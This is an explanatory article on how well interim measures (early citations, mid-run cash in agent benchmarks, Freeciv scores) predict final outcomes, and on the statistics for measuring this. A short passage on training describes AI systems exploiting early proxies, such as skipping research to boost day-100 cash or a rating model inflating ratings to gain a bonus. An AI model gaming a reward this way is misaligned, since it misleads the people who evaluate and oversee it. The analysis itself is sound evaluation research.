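# Early signals and final outcomes in long tasks: how well interim measures such as citations predict results, and what happens when they are graded

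## Tasks whose results arrive late

Some tasks show their result long after the work is done. A scientific paper can take a decade to influence its field. A company spends money on a product months before customers pay for it, and a city founded early in a strategy game may only benefit the player near the end. Funders, universities, AI developers and others who judge such work usually want an answer sooner, so they use something they can observe along the way as a sign of the final result. Evaluators of research have done this for decades, and evaluators of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, by writing code, calling tools or giving commands) now do it too because the tasks they set have grown long. The usefulness of an early sign varies a lot and depends partly on how it is used.

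A university might judge a biology paper after two years by its citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011), in *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, followed papers that Italian researchers published in 2001 until the end of 2008. Of the 6,041 biology papers, 879 had been cited by the end of 2001 and 4,702 by the end of 2008. Having no citations at the end of the first year was therefore weak evidence that a paper would remain uncited, because about three in four of those papers were cited later. Having none at the end of 2003 was stronger evidence, though a third of those papers were still cited later.

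*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million in the bank and grades it on the company's cash after 500 simulated days. A low balance on day 100 may mean that the company is badly run or that it has just invested, because advertising and research cost money at once while the revenue they bring comes weeks later. A high balance can also mislead. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, reached $6.58 million partway through a run, yet its best completed run ended with $33,000.

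The strategy game Freeciv keeps a running score for each player, based on things like citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. An evaluator could read it halfway through a game, at turn 60 of 120. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Freeciv positions and found that the higher-scoring position led to the worse final result in 26% of the pairs.

### Runs, horizons and checkpoints

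A *run* is one attempt at a task, from its start to its final outcome. The *final outcome* is the result the evaluator cares about, which is known only when the run ends or later. The *horizon* is the time or number of steps from the start of the run to its final outcome. An *interim signal* is any quantity the evaluator can observe before the run ends, and a *checkpoint* is a fixed point in the run when the evaluator reads it.

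| | Paper | Simulated company | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | one paper, from publication to the last count | one company, from day 1 to day 500 or bankruptcy | one game, from first turn to last |
| Horizon | eight years | 500 days | 120 turns |
| Final outcome | citations after eight years | cash at the end | score on the last turn |
| Interim signal | citations to date | current cash balance | current score |
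| Checkpoint | end of the second year | day 100 | turn 60 |

The designers of a game or simulation can decide in advance when it ends, but there is no set date when a paper's citations are final. Abramo and colleagues chose eight years as their end point, although citations continue to accumulate after that, because eight years is already much longer than a decision-maker would accept.

*Truncation* means ending a run before its natural end and grading what exists at that point. A company that goes bankrupt on day 190 has reached its natural end, so its run is not truncated. Truncation also differs from setting a shorter task, because the agent may have planned for a longer run. An agent that knows the company closes on day 100 has good reason to stop paying for research on day 80, but an agent planning for 500 days may not, even if the evaluator interrupts it on day 100. The effect of a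 cut therefore depends on what the agent knows about it. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 software tasks that take agents hours, the evaluators impose a time limit without telling the agents what it is.

*Partial credit* gives points for completed sub-goals, even if the whole task fails. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark, has 500 real problems from open-source Python software, and an agent scores on a problem only if its change to the code passes every test. Under a partial-credit rule, a change that passes nine tests in ten might earn 0.9. Partial credit is an interim signal only if evaluators award it at a checkpoint during the run. If they award it at the natural end of the run, it is a more lenient way to grade the final result.

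### Why evaluators do not simply wait

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of full runs using prices from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models through one particular agent program. The list covers three frontier models, Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June 2026, one pass with the cheapest and the most expensive of these cost the following:

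| Benchmark | Cheapest pass | Dearest pass | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 (Gemini) | $2,270 (Claude) | 517 |
| GAIA | $122 (GPT) | $1,305 (Claude) | 165 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 (Claude) | $935 (Gemini) | 500 |
| SWT-bench | $460 (GPT) | $810 (Gemini) | 500 |
| Commit0 | $64 (Gemini) | $674 (Claude) | 54 |

A problem in SWE-bench Verified thus costs between about $1.40 and $1.90, and a Commit0 task with Claude 5 costs about $12.50. Most companies can afford to run a full benchmark once. But a team that tunes an agent repeats the run after each change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, and Shi and colleagues mention dozens of runs in one development cycle. At these prices, two dozen runs of SWE-bench Verified cost roughly $17,000 to $22,500.

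The cost of an evaluation varies a great deal with the benchmark, the model and the software around it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of taking one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800, enough for a single pass over SWE-bench Verified at the prices on the OpenHands list. Long tasks are at the expensive end of the range. The best runs of the three strongest models in the simulated business cost between $153 and $348 each in fees to the model providers. In *SWE-Marathon*, a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full sweep with five attempts per task costs tens of thousands. The average attempt there used 27.2 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill), and the largest used 877.4 million, about 32 times as many. Trying each task only once or twice would be cheaper, but with tasks this long it would not be enough to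 tell similar systems apart.

The *citation window* is the period over which a paper's citations are counted. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), a longer window makes the count more accurate but the evaluation less timely. Abramo and colleagues consider two years sufficient in biology, biomedical research, chemistry, clinical medicine and physics, and three in engineering and the earth sciences, with mathematics needing longer. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) finds three years too short to capture the impact of most publications (80%). In economics, for instance, papers with at least five references and five citations took 4.08 years on average to collect their fifth citation.

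These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Italian study tests whether papers already rank roughly as they will later, while the 2025 study measures how long papers take to reach a fixed number of citations. The ranking can settle while the counts are still growing. Either way, a study of papers with mature citation records has to leave out recent ones. *SciImpact* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict scientific impact, uses citation counts up to mid-2025 but includes only papers from 2001 to 2020.

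### Instalments and stand-ins

Waiting longer solves the problem for some signals and not for others. Cash on day 100 is an early instalment of cash on day 500. Write X(t) for the interim signal at checkpoint t, and Y for the final outcome at horizon T. Then

Y = X(t) + R(t),

where R(t) is whatever the run adds or loses between t and T. All of the uncertainty sits in R(t), which is zero once t reaches T. Citations to date are an instalment of eventual citations in the same way, except that a paper cannot lose citations, so today's count is a floor under the final count. A cash balance is no such floor, and neither is a game score.

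Early results can still rank runs in the wrong order if the results yet to come are large and differ between runs. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) compares papers from 1981 that drew their citations early ("flashes in the pan") with papers that drew them late ("delayed"), scoring each group against the average for its field. After three years, the flashes in the pan had the highest scores and the delayed papers had the lowest, below the field average. After 20 years, the delayed papers led, mostly at more than twice the average, and the flashes in the pan came last. Some reversal was inevitable because the groups differ in when their citations arrive, but this one moved the bottom group to the top, and an evaluator who saw only the first three years of citations would have had no sign of it.

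Citations, by contrast, are a proxy for scientific value, a different kind of quantity that the evaluator expects to correlate with it. X(t) never becomes Y at any checkpoint, so waiting longer cannot by itself eliminate the difference between them.

The best evidence on the size of that gap comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which over 1,000 experts score research for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared provisional scores from the 2021 round with citation counts for 87,739 journal articles, adjusted for field and year. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from only 0.1 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent.

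Part of this gap comes from short citation periods and rough expert scores. Some of the articles had only a little over two years to collect citations, and with two experts per item, each expert had about 370 items to score in about a year. But a gap would probably remain however long one waited. Authors cite papers to refute them, to fill in background, or because they know the person who wrote them, and a citation count reflects influence on other researchers better than it reflects rigour or usefulness outside science. The alternative is to ask experts directly, but this is expensive. The 2014 round of the UK exercise cost an estimated £240 million to administer.

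A two-year citation count is part of the eight-year count and also a proxy for the paper's scientific value. A finding that early citations predict later ones therefore does not establish whether either count is a good measure of value. The same question now arises for AI systems that do research. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, says that standard benchmarks capture impact less well than any other dimension, and lists paper acceptance, leaderboard position and polished presentation among the weak substitutes. It favours evidence that other scientists have taken up the work, which requires waiting and following the work over time.

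### Four uses of an interim signal

Evaluators use interim signals in at least four ways. They forecast the outcome of a single run, as when an engineer sees a coding agent repeat the same edit in response to the same error message and stops it, expecting it to fail. They rank runs. A research office, for example, might rank one year's chemistry papers by early citations to guess which will have the most later. They rank the systems that produce the runs, as when a developer compares two models by their average cash on day 100. They also reward or train systems, as when a programmer adjusts a game-playing agent to make more of the moves that raised its score.

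An early signal can rank runs well but forecast their final results badly, or the reverse. Suppose every simulated company loses half its cash between day 100 and day 500. The day-100 balance then ranks the runs perfectly, but as a forecast of the final balance it is always twice the actual figure. If 95 runs in 100 fail, a rule that always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but cannot rank the runs.

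Systems are often easier to rank than single runs, because the errors on single runs partly cancel when averaged. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier UK work in which citation counts correlated at 0.2 with peer-review scores across some 25,000 single articles from 2008. For whole departments in ten subjects, the correlation between the peer-review ranking and median citations per paper was 0.7 to 0.8. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is enough to show that one cannot infer a signal's reliability for single papers from its reliability for departments.

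Shi and colleagues report something similar for AI agents. Their program predicted some successes early on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When it had no earlier runs with the same surrounding software to learn from, only 69% of those predictions were right at the setting the researchers chose. Even so, a ranking of 37 agents with some runs cut short almost matched the ranking from full runs. This was a fairly mild test, because the ranking used the program's predictions of failure, which were more dependable, and nearly nine in ten runs still continued to their natural end.

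Averaging does not remove an error that all runs of a system share. If one model always invests heavily in the first 100 days, it will look poor on day 100 in every run, and more runs will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Individual institutions can also change rank as citations accumulate. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012), in *A sensitivity analysis of research institutions' productivity rankings*, ranked Italian universities by the citations to their papers from 2001 to 2003, and repeated the ranking as more citations came in. In medicine, the earlier rankings of 54 universities differed from the 2008 ranking by less than one place on average. In mathematics and computer science, the Free University of Bolzano ranked 43rd of 58 with citations up to 2005, and 12th with citations up to 2008.

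Training is the most demanding use of an early measure because, unlike forecasting, it changes the system that produces the runs. An agent rewarded for cash on day 100 learns to skip research that would have brought in more cash by day 300. After training, early cash may no longer predict final cash as it did before.

How easily a training scheme can be gamed depends on what the system can influence. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model that learns to rate papers. Its reward is higher the closer its rating is to a score based on the paper's later citations. That score rises with citations until it reaches its maximum at about 50, and the model gets a bonus for rating papers favourably if they pass 150. The model cannot change an existing paper's citations, so it can increase its reward only by predicting better or, because of the bonus, by rating more generously. In *AI Can Learn Scientific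 Taste* (2026), a judge model learns to pick which of two papers from the same field and year drew more citations. Its verdicts then serve as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. Those ideas have no citations yet, so nobody can check the verdicts against them. If the judge overrates some kind of idea, training will push the second model towards ideas of that kind.

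## Measuring how prediction improves over time

An evaluator with records of finished runs can rank the runs by the interim signal at any checkpoint and compare that order with their order by final outcome. Repeating the comparison at later checkpoints gives a curve of agreement over time, which shows how long the signal takes to become useful. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when the two orders are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

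Ranks are useful here because final outcomes are often lopsided. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, so one paper with 5,000 citations among papers with 20 can largely determine the correlation. In a ranking, that paper is only one place ahead of the next. But ρ does not measure the size of the gaps between outcomes, which matters when a few runs account for most of the value.

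### Six laboratories

Suppose a funder ranks six laboratories by the citations to one year's papers. It makes an early ranking in the first year, a late one in the fifth, and the final one after eight years. The numbers are invented.

| Laboratory | Final rank | Early rank | Squared difference | Late rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
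| C | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 32 | | 4 |

When no two laboratories tie, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)),

where d is the difference between a laboratory's two ranks and n is the number of laboratories. For the early ranking this gives 1 - (6 × 32)/(6 × 35) = 0.09, and for the late one 1 - (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89. Six is a small number, but luck would rarely produce the late result. There are 720 ways to order six laboratories, and only 12 of them agree with the final order this well or better.

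The funder can also compare the laboratories in pairs. In the early ranking, seven of the 15 pairs are in the reverse of their final order: A is below B, D and F; C is below D, E and F; and E is below F. In the late ranking, only two pairs are reversed, A with B and E with F.

Kendall's τ, the other common rank correlation, is built on this count. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, define it as the probability that two randomly chosen items come in the same order on both measures, minus the probability that they come in opposite orders. Without ties, those two probabilities add up to 1. If D is the share of reversed pairs, then τ = (1 - D) - D = 1 - 2D, and so

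D = (1 - τ)/2.

The early ranking has τ = 8/15 - 7/15 = 0.07 and the late one has τ = 13/15 - 2/15 = 0.73, where the subtracted fractions are the reversed shares, 47% and 13%. The reversed share is probably the most useful of these numbers for someone choosing between two laboratories, since a share of 47% means that choosing by the early ranking is nearly a coin toss.

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are on different scales, and τ is usually closer to zero. Pohle and colleagues note that for unrelated quantities in large samples, ρ is one and a half times τ. A τ of 0.5 from one study is therefore no worse than a ρ of 0.7 from another. The measures also weight mistakes differently. Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, so one run that drops from first to last lowers ρ more than many runs that swap places with a neighbour.

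### Why the curve usually rises

As before, the final outcome Y is the score so far, now written S, plus the gain still to come, R. The covariance of two quantities, Cov, is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, Var, which measures how much it differs between runs. Therefore

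Cov(S, Y) = Cov(S, S + R) = Var(S) + Cov(S, R),

and dividing by the spread of each quantity gives the correlation:

corr(S, Y) = (Var(S) + Cov(S, R)) / √(Var(S) × Var(Y)).

Var(S) appears in the numerator because the score so far is part of the final score. As the run goes on, more of the outcome moves from R into S, and the correlation tends to rise for that reason alone. Only the other term, Cov(S, R), depends on whether runs that did well early also do well later.

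Pure luck gives a useful baseline. Suppose a run has T steps and each step adds an independent random amount with the same variance. After t steps, Var(S) is proportional to t, Var(Y) is proportional to T, and Cov(S, R) is zero. The formula reduces to

corr(S, Y) = √(t/T).

| Share of the run completed | Correlation | Spearman's ρ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 33% |
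| 50% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 10% |

The derivation is for the ordinary correlation, r. The last two columns assume bell-shaped (normal) scores, for which ρ is slightly lower than r and the reversed share is arccos(r)/π. The correlation rises steeply at first, reaching 0.5 after a quarter of the run, even though the first quarter does not help predict the other three.

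A match between two teams is a pair of such runs side by side. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) tracks the score difference through 40,747 games of basketball, American football and ice hockey, and finds that a random walk (a sum of independent random steps) describes it well, especially in basketball. For evenly matched teams, the theory predicts that the last tie is as likely to come in the second half as in the first. Either team is equally likely to win from a tie, so the half-time leader loses half of the games with a last tie in the second half, which gives the 25% of all games shown in the table.

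Statisticians who monitor clinical trials rely on the same property. *Improving interim decisions in randomized trials by exploiting information on short-term outcomes* (2019) proves that the evidence a trial has accumulated at an interim analysis, suitably scaled, is independent of the evidence still to come. This lets statisticians calculate the trial's chance of success, given the results so far.

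The psychologist John Anderson noticed in the 1930s that children's scores on intelligence tests correlate highly from one year to the next but less and less over longer gaps. *Continuity in Intellectual Growth from 12 Months to 9 Years* (Humphreys and Davey, 1988) describes his explanation, which is that a child who is tested again passes most of the items they passed the year before, plus some new ones. The later score therefore includes most of the earlier one, and this overlap would produce the pattern Anderson noticed if each year's gain were independent of the score at the start of the year. Roff checked whether gains were independent in 1941 and found that their correlations with starting scores averaged close to zero.

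Humphreys and Davey reprint correlations from a long-running study of twins in Louisville, Kentucky. The table lists the correlations with the score at age nine next to the values that √(t/T) would give if each year of life were an equal step.

| Age at the early test | Observed correlation with score at 9 | √(age/9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
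| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The match is closer than the formula's assumptions justify. Children do not develop in equal yearly steps, the study used different tests at different ages, and every test has some error, which helps to explain why the observed values fall below the formula near the end. In infancy, the curve did not rise: tests at three, six and nine months correlated at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.20 with the score at nine years. The curve usually rises when a signal accumulates, but no theorem guarantees a rise at every checkpoint.

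### What raises or lowers the curve

Lasting differences in quality make Cov(S, R) positive, because a better team or a better-run company gains more both before and after the checkpoint. Suppose quality and luck contribute equally to the variance of the final outcome. The correlation is then 0.43 at 10% of the run, 0.63 at 25% and 0.82 at 50%, compared with 0.32, 0.50 and 0.71 for luck alone. In general, if k is the variance due to quality divided by the variance due to luck in the final outcome, and f is the share of the run completed, the correlation is

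√(f(1 + k) / (1 + kf)).

When quality contributes four times as much variance as luck, the correlation already reaches 0.60 a tenth of the way through the run. Professional basketball is probably closer to the even split, since Clauset and colleagues estimate that team strength and chance have comparable influence on the final score difference. They also find that the trailing team scores at a slightly higher rate, and that this difference grows with the deficit. This makes Cov(S, R) smaller than differences in strength alone would make it.

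Compounding can raise the curve too. If companies have equal amounts of luck before and after the halfway point, the correlation between their cash at that point and their final cash is 0.71. If each company's cash is doubled at the halfway point and the later luck stays the same, every existing lead doubles and the correlation rises to 0.89. But compounding has this effect only if it enlarges the leads more than it enlarges the later luck. If every step multiplies a company's cash by an independent random factor, the logarithm of cash is again a sum of independent steps. Taking logarithms doesn't change the companies' ranks, so the rank correlation returns to its values for pure luck, however fast the companies grow.

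Investment pulls the other way, because it lowers S and raises R. Keep the same companies, with luck of variance 1 before the halfway point and again after it, and let them differ in how much they invest, also with variance 1. The effect depends on how much each invested dollar brings back by the end:

| Return per dollar invested | Var(S) + Cov(S, R) | Correlation with final cash |
|---|---|---|
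| $1.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| $2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $3.00 | -1 | -0.29 |

At a return of two dollars, the early balance has no correlation with final cash. At three dollars, companies with less cash at the halfway point tend to finish with more. The better the investments are, the more misleading the early balance becomes, provided that companies differ in how much they invest. If all companies invested the same amount, every early balance would be lower by the same sum and their ranking would not change.

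A low ρ can therefore have two causes. Luck after the checkpoint may decide most of the outcome, in which case no early signal will predict it much better. Or the early score may count spending as a loss, in which case a better signal could exist, such as cash plus the estimated value of the investments. An evaluator cannot tell which is true from the correlation alone.

### Overlap between the signal and the outcome

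In the random walk, the score at half-time has a correlation of 0.71 with the final score even though early performance reveals nothing about the system. An evaluator who wants to know whether strong starters go on to gain more should therefore correlate S with the remaining gain, R, which leaves out the part of the outcome that has already happened. In the example where quality and luck contribute equally, the halfway correlation with the final outcome is 0.82, only a little above the 0.71 for pure luck. The correlation with the remaining gain is 0.33, compared with zero for pure luck, which is a much clearer difference.

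Which correlation to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding when it is safe to stop and rank the runs needs the correlation with the final outcome. The overlap is informative in that case because money in the bank halfway through counts toward the final result. A claim that the first half measures skill needs the correlation with R.

Correlating S with R has a pitfall of its own when the score is a fresh measurement each time, such as a rating by an expert, rather than a running total. The evaluator then has to compute the gain as Y - S, and any error in S enters the gain with the opposite sign. Medical researchers have argued over this for years, because patients with worse scores just after a stroke appear to recover more. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard demonstration, in which two unrelated random variables X and Y still give a correlation of about -0.71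 between X and Y - X. *Recovery after stroke* gives the general formula:

r(X, Y - X) = (σ_Y × r(X, Y) - σ_X) / √(σ_Y² + σ_X² - 2σ_X × σ_Y × r(X, Y)),

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. When final scores vary much less than starting scores, the result is close to -1 almost regardless of how the two are related. The same thing would happen with coding agents if nearly all of them ended close to the maximum score, since those with the lowest early scores would have the most room to gain. Citations avoid this problem because an evaluator can count the ones from years three to eight directly. For ratings, a second, independent rating at the checkpoint helps: one serves as the signal and the other as the starting point for the gain.

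### Which runs are in the sample

Evaluators often pool runs that began in different circumstances, and this can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of the groups. Suppose half the companies in a set start with more capital, and within each half, cash at the checkpoint is unrelated to final cash. If the richer half is on average two within-group standard deviations ahead at both times, the pooled correlation is 0.5. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* explains this by splitting the pooled covariance into the covariance within each group and a term proportional to the difference between the groups' average early scores multiplied by the difference between their average final scores. If the group that starts ahead finishes behind, this term is negative, and pooling can hide a positive relation within the groups.

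The pooled ρ is correct for someone who will keep comparing runs from mixed starts, but wrong for a developer who wants to know which of two agents made better decisions from the same position. Liu and colleagues found that, from turn 50 on, final results reversed the interim ranking of two Freeciv games five to seven times as often when the games shared a start as when they did not. Calculating ρ separately for each start and then averaging corrects the problem.

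If an evaluator drops runs that fail early because they have no final score, ρ can come out too high or too low. Suppose that, of ten companies, the two with the most cash on day 100 later go bankrupt and finish last, while the other eight keep their order. ρ is 1 among the eight survivors but 0.02 over all ten, with the day-100 leader finishing tenth and the runner-up ninth. Now suppose that the early order of eight survivors has no relation to their final order, so ρ is zero. Adding two companies that were already last on day 100 and then failed raises it to 0.49.

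Both numbers in each case are reasonable measures, one for all the companies and the other for those that survive. But nobody knows on day 100 which companies will survive, so a correlation among survivors cannot guide a decision made on that day. A failed run has a final outcome, even if it is zero, and belongs in the ranking at every checkpoint. The same-start comparison in Freeciv leaves out games in which the player was eliminated, so it misses cases where a player with a high score lost everything.

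A similar distortion arises when the evaluator follows only runs that looked promising. A funder, for instance, may have final results only for the projects it chose to continue. The early scores S vary less among these runs, while later luck varies as much as before. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.71 across all runs, the correlation is 0.52 among the half with the best early scores and 0.38 among the top tenth. An extra dollar at the checkpoint still predicts the same extra amount at the end, but luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. Humphreys and Davey declined to use the reliability figures in test manuals partly because those figures depend on the range of talent in the group that took the test.

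If an organisation continues only the runs that score well at a checkpoint, its own records will make the checkpoint look like a poor predictor. To find out how well the checkpoint predicts final results, the organisation would have to let some low-scoring runs finish too.

### Ties

Early citation counts contain many ties. Of the 6,041 Italian biology papers described earlier, 5,162 had no citations at the end of the first year, so about 73% of all pairs tied at zero and cannot be ranked by their first-year counts, whichever statistic is used.

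Spearman's short formula does not hold when runs tie, so the evaluator has to give tied runs the average of the ranks they occupy and calculate an ordinary correlation on those ranks. Pohle and colleagues explain that ties can still keep ρ and τ far from 1, even when the relation is as strong as the data allow. For the biology papers, τ could not exceed 0.27 in the first year, whatever happened afterwards. The limit was 0.52 for τ_b, a common variant that partly corrects for ties. Part of the correlation's rise over time therefore comes from papers receiving their first citation and no longer being tied at zero.

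Pohle and colleagues recommend another statistic, Goodman and Kruskal's γ, which is τ calculated only on pairs that tie on neither measure. The choice between τ and γ also changes the calculated share of reversed pairs. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs keep their order, 20 are reversed and 20 tie. Then τ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5. Reversals are 20% of all pairs. The formula (1 - γ)/2 gives 25%, the share among untied pairs, while (1 - τ)/2 gives 30%, because it counts each tie as half a reversal. Any of the three figures is defensible, but readers need to know which one a study reports.

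The Freeciv figure of 26% is of the second kind, but it excludes more pairs. Liu and colleagues drop pairs with equal current scores and pairs whose final results differ by no more than twice the estimated error. Close pairs are the easiest to reverse, so including them would probably raise the rate. Excluding them makes sense when the aim is to find clear mistakes, but it makes the figure hard to compare with a reversed share derived from τ.

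### Too few runs

Long runs are expensive, so studies often have few of them. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a common formula for a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well:

tanh( arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2) / (n - 3)) ),

where r is the observed rank correlation. The functions arctanh and tanh stretch the scale near 1 and -1 and then return the result to it, which keeps the interval between those limits. For an observed ρ of 0.5:

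| Number of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | -0.23 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 |

With ten runs, a ρ of 0.5 could come from an excellent signal or from one that is useless or even slightly misleading. The evaluator can at least rule out both extremes with 100 runs.

Statisticians disagree about the formula for these intervals. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* cites studies in which such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Pohle and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found approximations of this type inaccurate, and they derive a replacement that also works with ties. The choice of formula affects the second decimal place more than the conclusion, because ten runs are too few under any method. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several resampling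 methods on simulated count data, which, like citation counts, have many ties. With samples of ten and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, the average interval for Spearman's ρ was longer than 1 with almost every method. It took about 50 observations before the intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

In the Freeciv study, Liu and colleagues report that the correlation between current and final score averaged 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, with ten games of each length. For ten games at a single checkpoint, the confidence interval would be 0.27 to 0.96 around a correlation of 0.81, and -0.55 to 0.70 around 0.12. The reported values are averages over 10 to 14 checkpoints, but these all come from the same ten games, so averaging reduces the uncertainty much less than extra games would. The decline may well be real, since the share of reversed pairs also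 rose, from 30% to 54%, but its size is very uncertain.

The sample size, n, should count independent runs. One run read at 20 checkpoints is still one run, and five attempts by the same model on the same task may be very similar. The Louisville study counted both twins of a pair, and Humphreys and Davey warn that its correlations are less stable than one would expect from the sample sizes. A simple way to handle this is to resample whole runs, or whole groups of related runs, and recalculate the entire curve each time. This also shows whether a rise between two checkpoints is larger than chance would produce. Separate intervals for the two checkpoints don't show this well, because both readings come from the same runs.

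### Finding the best few

Evaluators often want to identify only the winners, such as a few papers for a prize or the one agent to deploy. A high ρ over all runs does not mean that they can use the signal to do this. For example, among 100 runs, those ranked 1 to 10 at the checkpoint might each drop ten places by the end, while those ranked 11 to 20 each rise ten places and the rest stay where they were. None of the ten best runs would then have been in the top ten at the checkpoint. But the squared differences would sum to only 2,000, so ρ would be 0.99, and only 2% of pairs would be reversed.

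This can happen because 100 runs form 4,950 pairs, and only 45 of those lie within the top ten. Most of the agreement that ρ measures comes from telling good runs from bad ones, which is easy when they are far apart. Separating the best runs from the very good ones is harder because they are closer together, which is also why correlations shrink in a preselected group.

The example is extreme, but the problem also occurs in a milder form in ordinary data. Suppose scores are bell-shaped and the correlation between checkpoint and final scores is 0.71, the value expected at the halfway point if progress is pure luck. About 47% of the runs in the top tenth at the checkpoint then finish in the top tenth. At a correlation of 0.9, about 69% do, so an evaluator who kept only the early top tenth would still lose roughly three in ten of the eventual best. If outcomes are as unequal as citations, those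 lost runs could hold a large part of the total value.

An evaluator who needs to pick the best few should therefore measure the share of the final top ten that was already in the early top ten, or the value lost by choosing early. In the example of the six laboratories, B leads both the early and the late ranking, but A finishes first. A funder with money for one laboratory would have chosen B whether ρ was 0.09 or 0.89.

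## How well early citations rank papers later

Early citations are a good guide to a paper's rank after eight years, at least among papers of the same field and age. They are a poorer guide to its rank after thirty years, and weak evidence of whether its findings are correct.

### Rankings after one, two and three years

Abramo and colleagues ranked the Italian papers of 2001 by their citations at the end of each year and compared each ranking with the one at the end of 2008. The table gives Spearman's ρ for the largest field in each of eight disciplines.

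| Field | Papers | End of 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 1,818 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 2,018 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Oncology | 1,631 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Neurosciences | 1,543 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Physical chemistry | 1,203 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
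| Environmental sciences | 883 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Electrical engineering | 2,342 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Applied mathematics | 926 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The papers came out throughout 2001, so they were one to two years old at the end of 2002 and two to three at the end of 2003. In every field the biggest improvement came during 2002, when many papers received their first citation. Applied mathematics lagged the biomedical fields by about a year.

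Every count includes the earlier citations, so some of this agreement is automatic. But even if half of the eventual citations had arrived by the end of 2003, chance alone would give a ρ of about 0.69, and every field was above that. Early leads also tended to continue in a comparison by Abramo and colleagues that avoids this overlap. Astronomy papers in the top tenth at the end of 2001 averaged 13.46 citations during 2003, while papers with exactly one citation at the end of 2001 averaged 4.91. A 2005 study by Jonathan Adams, which they cite, likewise found a strong correlation between the citations British papers received in their first two years and those they received later.

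Early citation counts can correlate highly with later ones and still seriously misrank individual papers. Abramo and colleagues sorted the papers into five classes, one for papers without citations and four equal groups for the rest, and counted how many were at least two classes away from their 2008 class. At the end of 2001, 23% to 37% of papers were that far off, depending on the discipline. The range fell to 10% to 16% at the end of 2002. At the end of 2003, it was 4% to 8% in seven of the disciplines and 10% in mathematics.

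Eight years is also a short horizon for some fields. In engineering, mathematics, and the earth and space sciences, papers from 2001 drew more citations in 2008 than in any earlier year, so the 2008 total was still an interim count. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* describes a 2013 study by Jian Wang that compared short-term and long-term citation counts for all papers from 1980 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) reports that the short-term counts had low correlations with the totals after 31 years, and concludes that there is no reason to assume that the first three to five years predict long-term impact.

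The two studies are easier to reconcile given how many of a paper's citations come later. According to *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018), physics papers receive only 16% of their 30-year citations in the first two years. The share is 15% in biomedical research, 8% in the social sciences and 7% in psychology. If luck decided the rest, the rank correlation between the two-year count and the 30-year total would be between 0.25 and 0.38. Lasting differences between papers raise that figure, but only those that persist for decades raise it much.

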